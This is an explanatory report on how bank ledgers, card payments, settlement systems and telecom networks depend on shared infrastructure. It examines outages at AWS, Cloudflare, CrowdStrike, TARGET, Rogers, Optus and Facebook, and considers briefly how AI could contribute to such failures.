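# How finance, records and communications depend on digital infrastructure, and how an AI-driven failure could spread

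## What do bank balances, debt records and communications run on?

Bank balances, mortgages and shareholdings are entries in computer databases. Banks, card companies, stock markets and land registries keep these databases and update them by exchanging messages over telecommunications networks. Phone calls and text messages travel over many of the same networks, and the databases and networks all need electricity. A fault in a shared network or power supply can therefore interrupt services that seem unrelated.

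Artificial intelligence (AI) has made officials more concerned about such faults. In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that highly capable AI systems can increase the scale, speed and sophistication of cyberattacks, as Tronco reported in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (2026). An AI system could also cause a fault without an attacker, for instance by making a wrong change to software that many firms rely on. How far either kind of fault would spread depends on what the records are and which machines are needed to complete a customer's payment.

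### Deposits and loans as ledger entries

A bank deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer. Someone with £1,000 in a current account has a claim on the bank for that amount, but does not own any particular notes in a vault. The bank meets the claim by handing over cash or making payments on the customer's behalf. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) call such a claim an IOU in *Money in the modern economy*, an introduction for the Bank of England. They put deposits at 97% of the money that the British public held in December 2013. Notes and coins made up the rest.

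The bank records these claims in a ledger, a database that lists each account, its balance and the entries that changed it. When one customer pays another at the same bank, the ledger software lowers the payer's balance and raises the recipient's, and no money leaves the bank.

A loan is the reverse entry, in which the customer owes the bank. When a bank grants a £200,000 mortgage, it records the borrower's promise to repay as an asset of that amount and simultaneously credits £200,000 to the borrower's account. McLeay, Radia and Thomas, in *Money creation in the modern economy*, describe this as the main way new deposits are created. A signed contract creates the debt, and the ledger entry shows how much of it remains.

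The borrower now pays the seller of the house, whose account is at a different bank. Changing the two balances is not enough, because they are in separate ledgers and the seller's bank will not take on a new £200,000 debt to the seller without being paid. The borrower's bank pays it in reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Payments between banks therefore depend on a third ledger, run by the central bank.

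### One card payment, step by step

Cards accounted for 61% of UK payments in 2023, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025), and in 2021 Visa and Mastercard together handled over 95% of card payments by value. Both companies run what the regulator calls a four-party scheme. The cardholder has an account with an issuer, the bank that provided the card. The merchant has a contract with an acquirer, a bank or payment firm that processes its card transactions. The scheme operator, Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules and connects the two sides.

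The Reserve Bank of New Zealand divides an electronic payment into an instrument and a device that accepts it, an instruction, authorisation, clearing and settlement. For example, a customer might tap a Visa debit card to pay for £40 of groceries in a British shop on a Saturday.

The terminal reads the card and sends a request to the acquirer over the shop's broadband or a mobile connection. The request may pass through another firm on the way, since the Payment Systems Regulator (2021) treats terminals and payment gateways (the software that passes on the request) as products separate from acquiring. The acquirer forwards the request to Visa's Authorisation system, which passes it to the issuer. Visa reported in a 2023 assessment that it ran the main copies of its European authorisation and clearing systems in the UK and kept contingency copies in US data centres.

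The issuer's computers check the account, the card's status and the bank's own risk rules, then send back an approval or refusal by much the same route. If the payment is approved, the issuer usually places a hold on £40 of the customer's balance. No money has moved between banks yet. The news site Silicon Canals explains that the shop can hand over the groceries because the issuer guarantees payment to the acquirer as long as the transaction follows the scheme's rules.

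Clearing means working out who owes what to whom after a set of transactions. Visa's Clearing and Settlement system does this for the £40 purchase and every other purchase in the same cycle, then reduces the result to one figure per participant. For example, if Bank A owes Bank B £50 million, B owes Bank C £40 million and C owes A £30 million, the debts total £120 million. After netting, only £20 million has to change hands, because A pays £20 million (50 − 30), B receives £10 million (50 − 40) and C receives £10 million (40 − 30). These figures do not include the individual purchases, so a bank that lost the underlying records could not use the net figures to rebuild its customers' accounts.

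Settlement is the final transfer of money that pays off what the participants owe. Sterling card payments settle in the Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS), the central bank ledger in which banks hold their reserves. The Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS* describes RTGS as an accounting system that receives the net amounts from Visa, debits the accounts of the institutions that owe money and credits the others. In 2024, RTGS settled an average of about £2.2 billion a day for Visa and £1.4 billion for Mastercard. Visa works in 24-hour cycles. According to an older Bank of England description, weekend cycles settle on the next business day, so the payment for the Saturday groceries would settle on Monday.

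Between Saturday and Monday, Visa carries the risk that a European member bank fails to pay. It accepts ultimate responsibility for settlement with these members once a transaction has cleared, and it monitors their exposures and collects collateral from them (Visa, 2026). This covers a member that runs out of money, but it would help less if the clearing system itself stopped, because nobody would have calculated how much each member owed.

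Card payments are numerous but small, and they made up less than 0.5% of the £747 billion that passed through RTGS on an average day in 2024. Large payments go through CHAPS, which the Bank of England also operates. CHAPS settles each payment individually and immediately. This removes the risk that builds up while participants wait for a net settlement, but it requires more liquidity, meaning money a bank can use immediately to make the day's payments. CHAPS handles around 0.5% of UK payments by number and 92% by value. Solicitors commonly use it to complete house purchases, so the £200,000 in the mortgage example would probably go through CHAPS.

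### Records of securities, mortgages and land

Shares and bonds have their own ledger. In the UK, Euroclear UK & International runs CREST, which settles trades in shares, government bonds and money market instruments. CREST transfers the security at the same time as RTGS transfers the money, so that neither side of a trade hands over its part without receiving the other's. On an average day in 2024, this arrangement settled about £392 billion, more than the £344 billion that went through CHAPS.

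A mortgage is recorded in two places. The lender's ledger holds the balance, the interest and the repayment history. A public land register lists the property's owner and the lender's claim on it. HM Land Registry keeps that register for England and Wales. In the United States, county offices generally record deeds and mortgages, so no single national database holds them all. A lender that lost its ledger could still use the register to confirm its claim on a house, but the register would not normally show how much the borrower currently owed.

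### What a call or a message needs

These ledgers are of little use to customers who cannot reach them, and customers reach them largely over the same networks that carry calls and messages. A phone or building connects to its telecom operator through the access network, which consists of radio masts and fibre or copper lines. The access network connects to the core network, the central computers that the operator uses to check that a subscriber may use the service, set up calls and hand traffic to other operators.

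Traffic between operators depends on routing. Each network announces to its neighbours which numerical addresses it can reach, and machines called routers use those announcements to choose a path for the traffic. If a network's announcements disappear, the rest of the internet cannot reach it, even if every computer inside it still works.

Apps identify servers by name, so a phone opening a messaging app first looks up the server's numerical address in the domain name system, a worldwide directory. It then checks a digital certificate, a signed file in which a trusted organisation vouches that an encryption key belongs to that name. Without this check, an impostor could pose as the messaging service. The caller's handset does not need to do this lookup for an ordinary phone call, although operators use similar tools inside their own networks.

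Certificates expire on a set date, so a device can check them reliably only if its clock is roughly right. Mobile masts often need time accurate to within a few millionths of a second to keep neighbouring masts from interfering with each other. Many get it from navigation satellites.

All of these systems run on electricity. ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026), a report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications and two partner institutions, calls power grids the foundational layer of digital infrastructure, on which networks, data centres and payment systems depend. During a power cut, batteries and generators work only until their charge or fuel runs out. Over 99% of international internet traffic travels through submarine cables, according to the same report.

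A card payment uses every one of these layers:

| Layer | Where a card payment uses it |
|---|---|
| Access network | The shop's broadband line or mobile connection links the terminal to the outside world |
| Core network | The shop's telecom operator carries the request towards the acquirer |
| Routing | The request crosses the networks of the acquirer, the scheme and the issuer, partly over private links |
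| Domain names | Terminals and gateways that connect over the internet look up the acquirer's address |
| Digital certificates | The terminal or gateway confirms that it has reached the real acquirer before it sends card data |
| Accurate time | Certificate checks, transaction records and the daily cut-off for clearing all rely on clocks |
| Electricity | The terminal, the till, the network equipment and each firm's data centre need power |

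The strength of the dependence varies from row to row. Private links between large financial firms reduce their exposure to trouble on the public internet. The dependence on timing is harder to judge. In one ITU scenario, a solar storm disturbs satellite timing, and clearing systems reject transactions because they can no longer establish their order. The scenario is hypothetical, and a card scheme that clears once a day can probably tolerate larger clock errors than a stock exchange. Submarine cables matter little to a purchase within one country, but if Visa had to switch to its American contingency copies, a payment from a British customer to a British shop would presumably cross the Atlantic twice.

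Banks and messaging services also need somewhere to run their software, and many of them rent it from the same few cloud providers.

### How far digital payment has replaced cash

Two people who exchange a banknote need none of the layers in the table, but cash makes up a smaller share of payments each year. In the UK, it fell from 45% of all payments in 2015 to 17% in 2020 and 8% in 2025, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance in Payment Expert's *Faster Payments now UK’s second most-used payment method* (2026). In Sweden, 5% of people paid cash for their most recent purchase in a shop in 2025, down from 40% fifteen years earlier, according to a survey of about 2,000 people in the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). The decline has been slower in the United States, where cash fell from about a third of consumers' payments in 2016 to 14% in 2025, according to O’Brien and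 Phelps's *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026), a Federal Reserve survey.

These percentages measure different things. The British figure includes payments by businesses and automatic bill payments, which few people would make in cash, so it understates the role of cash in shops. The Swedish figure covers only payments in shops. The closest American figure is the share of in-person payments made in cash, which was around 20% in 2025. The shift away from cash is less advanced in the euro area, where the Riksbank notes that cash is still the most common way to pay in shops.

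Many people can still have access to cash even when it makes up a small share of payments. In 2026, 61% of people in the UK had used cash in the previous two weeks, down from 73% in 2024, according to LINK (2026), which runs the country's cash machine network. O'Brien and Phelps found that 76% of American consumers carried some cash, with average holdings of $69, which is enough for a few days of small purchases. Cash has already served as a fallback. Tronco reports that some American merchants and local governments took only cash after a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's data and demands payment) hit the payment processor BridgePay in February 2026. This works only if shops accept cash, and about one in three Swedes who had wanted to pay in cash had met a shop that refused. People also need to have the cash already, because a cash machine normally needs approval from the customer's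 bank before it pays out.

### Terms for different kinds of failure

A *systemic failure* stops a service for a large part of the economy, not just for the firm where it began. The 2025 blackout in Spain was one because, according to the ITU, it knocked out telecommunications across Spain and Portugal. A failure can reach that far in several ways.

A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss stops a whole service because nothing else can take over its work. The only submarine cable linking Tonga to the rest of the world was a single point of failure. A volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and the country lost its connection for five weeks.

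In a *common-mode failure*, several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took Microsoft systems offline, which locked out payroll providers' clients and delayed some employees' pay, as Tronco recounts.

A *cascade* is a chain in which one system's failure causes the next to fail. In the Spanish blackout, for example, the sudden loss of 15 gigawatts of power brought down phone and internet services that were otherwise working.

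Neither the ITU nor Tronco reports that AI played a part in these events. An *AI-driven failure* is a disruption in which AI is a cause at some step, whether as an attacker's tool, a system that acts wrongly, a shared component that fails, or the reason for a rushed change. For example, if an AI model exposed a flaw in a bank's software, and the bank rushed out a faulty fix that stopped its card authorisations, that would be an AI-driven failure even though the bank itself ran no AI.

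## Where are the single points of failure in banking and computing?

A card payment goes through only if every service it needs is working. Engineers say that such components are in series. If they fail independently, the chance that they all work is the product of their individual chances, so the system is less reliable than any one of them. A service that is available 99.9% of the time, for example, is down for about 9 hours a year. A payment that needs ten such services is available 0.999^10, or about 99.0%, of the time, so it is unavailable for roughly 87 hours a year.

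| Services in the chain | Hours down a year if each is available 99.9% of the time | Hours down a year if each is available 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 87 | 9 |
| 30 | 259 | 26 |

A firm that wants 99.9% uptime from a chain of ten services needs 99.99% uptime from each supplier, or less than an hour of downtime a year.

Services that share a component do not fail independently. If all ten services a payment depends on run in one data centre and stop only when it stops, the payment is down for 9 hours a year, instead of the 87 expected if they failed independently. The firm has fewer outages, but each one also takes down every other firm in the data centre.

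Each of the four failures below began in a component that many firms share. None was an attack, and no operator named AI as the cause.

### A cloud region: Amazon Web Services, October 2025

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area, run by one provider that rents computing to customers. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) region in Northern Virginia began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 (7:48 am on Monday in Britain).

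According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption started with the domain name records for DynamoDB, a database service used by customers and other AWS services. These records change constantly as AWS adds and removes equipment, so software maintains them. One program, the Planner, draws up lists of the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the newest list. The copies run in separate locations so that updates can continue if one location fails.

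That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before it started, it correctly confirmed that its list was newer than the one in force. But by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old lists, including the one that had just come back into use. DynamoDB's name now led to no address, and the records were so inconsistent that no Enactor could repair them.

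The safeguard missed the fault because it checked the age of the list only once, at the start. The spare copies of the Enactor protected AWS against the loss of a location, but they also made this fault possible, because it required two Enactors working at once.

Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the records in a little over two and a half hours. The whole region took about fourteen and a half hours to recover because other systems had fallen behind. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew its claim on each server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB came back, so many claims had lapsed that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers cut incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service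 because new machines were still waiting for their network settings, and engineers had to switch the checks off.

Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout the outage. A bank could therefore have kept operating in the region if its software did not use DynamoDB and needed no new machines, but many financial firms were not in that position. Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland took several hours to restore their services, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Financial Institutions News also lists the London Stock Exchange Group's data services among those affected. In the United States, the outage disrupted the payment app Venmo, the banking app Chime, the broker Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as The Paypers reported. It also affected the messaging app Signal. Square, which processes payments for shops, was working again by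 11:15 am after an internal fix, according to Payment Expert's running log (2025). The region recovered many hours later, so recovery depended partly on how each customer had built its own systems.

### A traffic and security layer: Cloudflare, November 2025

Traffic to many websites first passes through the network of a company such as Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and delivers pages faster. If that network fails, visitors see an error page even when the website's own computers are working.

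Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage on 18 November 2025 to a change that its staff had made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change was meant to improve security and reliability, but it also caused a query to return duplicate entries. Cloudflare used that query to build a file for its bot detection tool, listing the traits used by a machine-learning model to distinguish people from programs. The file normally held about 60 traits, and the software that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed.

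Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly. Updating this fast left no trial stage in which a bad file would affect only a few machines. Cloudflare also appears to have trusted the file because it had generated the file itself. One of the remedies it announced was to check such files as strictly as customers' input. The machine-learning model's scores played no part in the crash, and an oversized settings file for any other tool on the same path could have caused the same failure.

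Cloudflare's staff were slow to diagnose the failure because the symptoms led them to suspect a flood of hostile traffic. The change was reaching the database's machines gradually, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its own network, happened to go down at the same time. Staff stopped the faulty files at 14:24, about three hours after the errors began. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after they put back an older file, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

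ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring business owned by Cisco, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. Cloudflare's account names no banks or payment firms, so this case is weaker evidence about finance than the AWS outage. But it shows how a bank that used such a service could lose its website and app while its ledger stayed intact. Sites on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned real people away. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, which would have made it harder to switch off the faulty feature or send traffic by another route.

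### Security software on every machine: CrowdStrike, July 2024

Spreading computers across several data centres does not protect against a flaw in software that runs on all of them. CrowdStrike sells a program, called a sensor, that monitors each computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mismatch, present since February 2024, between a new type of detection rule with 21 fields and a sensor that supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this made no difference, because every rule of that type had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the last field. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. When the sensor looked for a 21st value, it read past the end of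 its list and crashed Windows.

Several checks could have caught this. CrowdStrike's tests had all used the wildcard. Its validation software checked the new rule as if the sensor would supply 21 values. Several earlier rules of the same type had worked, which made the new one look safe. Microsoft's certification programme did not cover the rule, because it tests each sensor release with the rule files that exist at the time, and CrowdStrike treats later files as settings, not as new code. CrowdStrike also did not stage the rollout of such files by sending them to a small group of machines first. It now does, and it has given customers more control over when they receive the files.

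The CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows machines into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its level the week before the update. Recovery took days because a computer that crashes on startup may not stay running long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

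The effect on banks was uneven. The outage affected HSBC servers for 38 hours but only 40 of the bank's customers, according to figures UK banks gave to Parliament, reported in GRIP's *Major UK banks had 803 hours of outages in the last two years*. GRIP suggests the servers may not have been critical, or HSBC's backup systems may have worked well. The delays to payroll were more serious. A common-mode failure can therefore hit a very large number of machines without stopping every service that uses them.

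### A central settlement system: TARGET, February 2025

Banks can choose their cloud providers and security products, but they have much less choice about where to settle large payments. T2 is the euro area's counterpart to Britain's RTGS, and a sister system, T2S, settles securities trades. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs both with the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. At the end of 2025, T2 had 951 direct participants, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. In addition, 69 other financial systems settled through it, including 31 retail payment systems and 14 central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller in financial trades.

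On 27 February 2025 a component in the storage hardware failed, and the mechanism that should have taken over failed at the same moment. The supplier called this combination unprecedented. Nobody had changed any software. Problems began in T2S at 08:07 Frankfurt time and in T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

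The ECB had a second site ready, but staff waited most of the day before switching to it. Reuters (2025) reconstructed the decision from interviews with officials and the ECB's messages to banks. Crisis managers first blamed an error in the database that the two systems share. Switching would have copied such an error to the second site, so staff searched the transactions for it while the systems were offline. They identified the defective hardware only in the afternoon. The switch began shortly before 4 pm, and settlement resumed at 6 pm.

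Based on these times, T2S was down for almost ten hours and T2 for just under eight. The ECB's annual report reverses the two figures, which looks like a mistake.

At 11:30 am the ECB opened an emergency channel for critical payments. Banks had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through. The payment system normally handles hundreds of thousands a day. The rest waited in a queue. Staff worked into the early morning to clear most of it, but some payments reached banks too late to process the next day. More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, waited for welfare payments, and many salaries and pensions in Austria were late. One Dutch broker told Reuters that some of his clients had paid interest on borrowed money that never arrived.

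The timing limited the harm. The following day was the end of the month, when many public employees and pensioners are paid. Alistair Milne, a finance professor, told Reuters that if the outage had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not yet arrived.

T2 was still available 99.8% of the time that year, above its target of 99.7%. The ECB measures availability over about 16 hours of each business day, so the target allows roughly 12 hours of downtime a year. One lost day and a few minutes lost every week can produce the same annual percentage, but they affect salary and welfare payments very differently.

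A backup had also failed to help during an outage in 2020, when the second site did not start, as Finextra reported. A review by the consultancy Deloitte criticised the testing of failover, the switch from a failed system to its backup. The ECB responded with an overhaul, which it had recently finished when the hardware failed in 2025. Its report on that failure led to 20 further actions, most of them complete by the end of the year. T2 had two short outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026, both caused by the same software update, according to The Paypers (2026).

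### How concentrated the suppliers are

Cloud computing has the clearest figures. In its coverage of the October 2025 outage, Retail Banker International put AWS at up to 30% of the global market, Microsoft Azure at about 20% and Google Cloud at 13%, for a combined share of up to 63%. These figures cover all customers, so the shares among banks could be higher or lower. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the UK Treasury named those three companies and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026, so it evidently considers the sector's dependence on them serious.

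Some steps in payment processing are more concentrated than others. A British merchant can choose among many acquirers, but nearly all its card sales pass through Visa or Mastercard and then settle in RTGS.

Good public figures on core banking software, which banks use to keep their ledgers of accounts, are hard to find. A count of each supplier's clients would also be hard to interpret, because one client may be a national bank and another a small savings institution. Two banks with the same software may also run it on different computers, so both would have the software's flaws, but a power cut could stop one without stopping the other.

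Market shares also do not show how often suppliers cause outages. In the figures that UK banks gave to Parliament, third parties caused 33 of 151 outages, or 22%. Shared suppliers are still a concern because a single fault can stop many firms at once.

An individual bank has little reason to take that into account. Suppose two banks run their own data centres and each is down for 20 hours a year, at random times. Both will be down together for less than three minutes a year on average. If both move to the same cloud region and it is down for 10 hours a year, each bank halves its own downtime, but customers of both are cut off together for those 10 hours. Each bank has made a sensible choice, but the payment system as a whole has become more fragile. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about security in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial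 Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund. They write that firms' private incentives to address cyber risk may fall short of what society needs, so governments have to intervene.

### Why a bank often cannot see its suppliers' suppliers

A bank that wants to avoid shared suppliers may have trouble finding them, because it may never see the contracts its direct suppliers have with other firms. For example, a bank might buy fraud screening from one company and identity checks from another, and count them as separate suppliers. If both companies rent computers in Northern Virginia, one fault there could stop both services. Either company could also move to that region after the bank has completed its review.

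The Cloudflare outage disrupted OpenAI and Anthropic, so a bank that used one of their AI models could have lost access to it that day, even if the bank had never done business with Cloudflare.

Cloud providers have also been reluctant to explain how their systems work. In 2021 the Bank of England complained about their secrecy, Finextra reported. The providers have some reason for it, because attackers could use a detailed description of a data centre's weak points. But the secrecy means customers have to rely on a provider's assurances that its regions are independent of one another.

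The AWS outage showed the limits of that independence. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one common type of login could not run queries on Redshift, an AWS database for analysing data. Redshift was looking up their user groups through a service in Northern Virginia. AWS described this as a defect, so customers could not have found the link in a design document. Some customers outside the region also had trouble signing in to the console they use to manage their systems. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because another AWS system sent it invalid account data.

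A firm cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same supplier. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this now applies to AI models as well as cloud computing, because many financial services rely on the same few model providers. A regulator could spot the overlap by collecting every firm's list of suppliers. UK rules already require financial firms to map the resources behind each important service, but a map based on a firm's own contracts will probably show only its direct suppliers.

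Supervisors have started to ask banks to do more than map their dependencies. In *What the Bank of England’s 2026 Letter Means for UK Tech Resilience* (2026), the industry group techUK interprets the Bank's letter to deposit-takers as requiring them to be able to show that important services would continue if a critical technology provider failed. A bank can rehearse such a failure by shutting down its own systems one at a time, but it cannot shut down part of AWS in Virginia to find out which of its suppliers would stop working.

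## What fails when a communications network fails?

In July 2022, the Canadian telecom operator Rogers Communications lost its national network for about a day, and many services that depended on it failed too. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone or internet service. Debit payments stopped, and many people could not reach 911, the emergency number. The most detailed account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an engineering review for the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator.

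### One routing change at Rogers

Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. At 4:43 am on 8 July, during the sixth phase, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' access lines to the core. The filter had stopped those routers from sending the full list of internet routes to other routers inside Rogers. Without it, they sent the whole list to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. By 4:58 the core routers could no longer carry traffic.

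Rogers had spare links and sites, which protect a network when a cable breaks or a building loses power. They did not help here because every core router received the same flood of routing data. A limit on how much of this data a core router would accept could have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one. Mobile and fixed-line services shared the core, so both failed. Xona Partners considers the shared core a common design choice that balances cost against performance, not a flaw. Rogers has since decided to build a separate core for its mobile network.

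Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. Its risk-scoring algorithm gave weight to the success of earlier phases, and by the sixth phase the rating had dropped to low. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior managers. But the success of the earlier phases was little evidence that deleting this filter was safe. CrowdStrike's faulty rule had looked safe for much the same reason. Xona Partners does not describe the algorithm as AI, but it notes that telecom operators have begun to use AI to configure and troubleshoot their networks. An AI system that judged changes by past success could make the same error.

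### Payments and emergency calls

Interac runs Canada's debit card network and e-Transfer, a service for sending money between bank accounts. Both became unavailable during the Rogers network outage, on a day when Interac (2022) would normally handle nearly 25 million transactions. According to Central 1's *Alert!*, an incident report for credit unions, the e-Transfer disruption lasted from 4:45 am on Friday to 5:24 am on Saturday. Royal Bank of Canada reported trouble with cash machines, shop terminals and online banking, according to Bloomberg's *Banks, Payments Hit as Rogers Suffers Major Network Failure in Canada*. Some customers could not log in to banks that were working normally. Access Credit Union's *Nationwide Rogers network outage impacting banking services* warned that Rogers subscribers would not receive the text-message codes they needed for online banking.

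Payments Canada's *Q3 Delivery Roadmap update* (2022) reported that Lynx, the country's system for large payments, and its retail clearing system stayed fully operational during the outage. Banks could still settle with each other, but many of their customers had no way to send a payment instruction. By contrast, during the 2025 TARGET outage, Europeans could reach their banks, but the banks could not settle.

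Interac responded by promising to add "supplier diversity" to its existing backup connections, which suggests that too many of them had run through Rogers. A second line from the same operator can keep a payment company connected if a digger cuts one cable, but not if the operator's core network fails.

Many emergency calls failed because Rogers's radio masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. A mobile phone that finds no signal from its own operator will normally place an emergency call over any other network in range. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G equipment when Rogers's core network briefly recovered, and some newer phones switched to a competitor. According to the published review, which withholds the share of calls that succeeded, a large proportion of customers could not reach 911. Removing the SIM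 card could have helped a phone connect to another network, but Rogers did not tell its customers this.

Public warnings failed too. Pelmorex, the company that distributes Canada's emergency alerts, learned of the outage from news reports and contacted Rogers. It then sent an alert for a town in Saskatchewan. Rogers's alert platform received the message but could not deliver it to any phone.

### Optus and the fault that the operator missed

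Unlike the complete outage at Rogers, which staff could not miss, a partial fault can last for hours before the operator notices it. This happened at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom company, on 18 September 2025.

Shortly after midnight, Optus and its contractor Nokia began a routine firewall upgrade. Optus had rated it as low risk, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, found at least ten mistakes. RNZ (2025) reported that Optus gave Nokia the wrong instructions, and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls that passed through it. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not.

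The Optus fault lasted almost 14 hours. About 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, but by July 2026 the figure was two.

Optus's chief executive said the company's monitoring had shown nothing abnormal and did not track emergency calls separately, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Six hundred calls in 14 hours is less than one a minute, so losing them would barely change total traffic. Customers phoned Optus's call centres about the problem early in the day, but The Edge Singapore reports that senior teams did not learn of it for more than 13 hours. An operator that counted completed emergency calls separately could have found the fault within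 minutes.

That afternoon, Optus told DITRDCSA, the federal department responsible for communications, that the problem was over and might have affected up to ten calls. The department did not learn the full impact until about a day later. In July 2026 the regulator took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency call obligations. Optus's subsidiaries had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over emergency calls in a November 2023 outage, according to ACMA (2026).

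Many phones also failed to switch to another operator's network for emergency calls, which they can do only if they detect that their own network has failed. Schott considered this a possible problem for the whole industry. Rogers's customers had a similar problem three years earlier.

### Repairs that need the broken network

Engineers usually repair a network remotely, by sending commands over a network. If they use the same network that has failed, they lose access to their tools, and the repair depends on the service it is meant to restore.

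Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began when an engineer ran a command during routine maintenance to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private fibre network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked it but had a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

The fault then spread to Facebook's domain name servers. Each server was set to withdraw its routes from the internet if it could not reach the data centres. This setting is sensible when one site fails, because traffic goes to the others. That day every site lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their routes. They were still working, but nobody could reach them. Facebook's apps, including WhatsApp, were unavailable for more than seven hours, according to ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis*.

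Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres, and many of their diagnostic tools had stopped working because they relied on the same domain name servers. The separate network kept for emergency access was also down. The company had to send people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed the repair. Facebook still thought strong security was worth the occasional slow recovery.

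When Rogers's core network failed, its engineers also lost the network they used to manage equipment, which ran over that core. The operations centre had no connection from another company. Most staff had Rogers phones and Rogers internet at home, so managers struggled to assemble a team. About five hours into the outage, the company began sending SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. At first the engineers could not read the error logs from the crashed routers. They had also made several changes that night and reversed the wrong one first. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Before they found it, Rogers's technology chief warned competitors about possible cyberattacks.

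An operator needs a separate channel for repairing the network when it fails, which engineers call out-of-band access. Xona Partners recommends a management network that is physically and logically separate from customers' traffic, with backup connections from other operators at the most important sites. Facebook's experience shows that the channel also needs its own way of looking up addresses and checking logins, because engineers can't use a working line if they can't sign in. Key staff need phones on another network. The operator also has to test all of this with the main network switched off, since a hidden dependence on that network may not show up otherwise.

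Such a channel requires extra lines and gives attackers another way in. An operator that makes the channel easy to use in an emergency may also make it easier to misuse at other times.

### Cables, satellite time and electricity

A network also depends on equipment that software cannot replace. The eruption that cut off Tonga destroyed 80 kilometres of its cable, and the nearest repair ship was more than 4,200 kilometres away, according to the ITU. Places with several cables usually lose some capacity rather than all contact. Cuts in the Red Sea in 2024, for example, disrupted about a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe.

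The ITU report, written with the UN disaster risk office UNDRR and the university Sciences Po, contains three scenarios of large digital failures, with figures that are illustrative rather than forecasts. In one, several undersea Pacific cables break at once. Satellites can carry about 8% of normal traffic, and the fastest repair ship is nine days away and needs permission from three countries to cross their waters. Regional financial clearing stops after 48 hours. A domestic payment would be at risk only if one of its steps took place abroad, so the location of a bank's computers matters as much as the number of cables.

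The space scenario involves a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859. Navigation satellites stop providing reliable time two hours after the storm arrives, and clearing systems lose track of the order of transactions. Published estimates of the chance of such a storm in the next decade range from under 2% to about 12%.

The order of transactions can decide whether a payment is valid. Suppose an account holds £100, and two computers record a £50 deposit and a £120 payment at almost the same moment. If the deposit came first, the account can cover the payment. If it came second, the account is £20 short. The bank can compare the timestamps, but if each clock can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, it can be sure of the order only when the timestamps are more than 2ε apart. With clocks accurate to a millionth of a second, a gap of three millionths is enough. If the possible error grows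 to 10 milliseconds, the bank cannot be sure of the order when timestamps are within 20 milliseconds of each other, and a busy stock exchange may receive many buy and sell orders in that time.

The scenario is probably too fast because it omits backup clocks. A computer that loses the satellite signal can continue on its own clock, which drifts gradually. A clock that gains one part in a million is about 86 milliseconds wrong after a day (86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000,000). That would be a serious problem for an exchange, although atomic clocks drift far less. A single central ledger such as RTGS can number payments as they arrive, without comparing clocks. Mobile masts would probably have trouble before most payment systems did.

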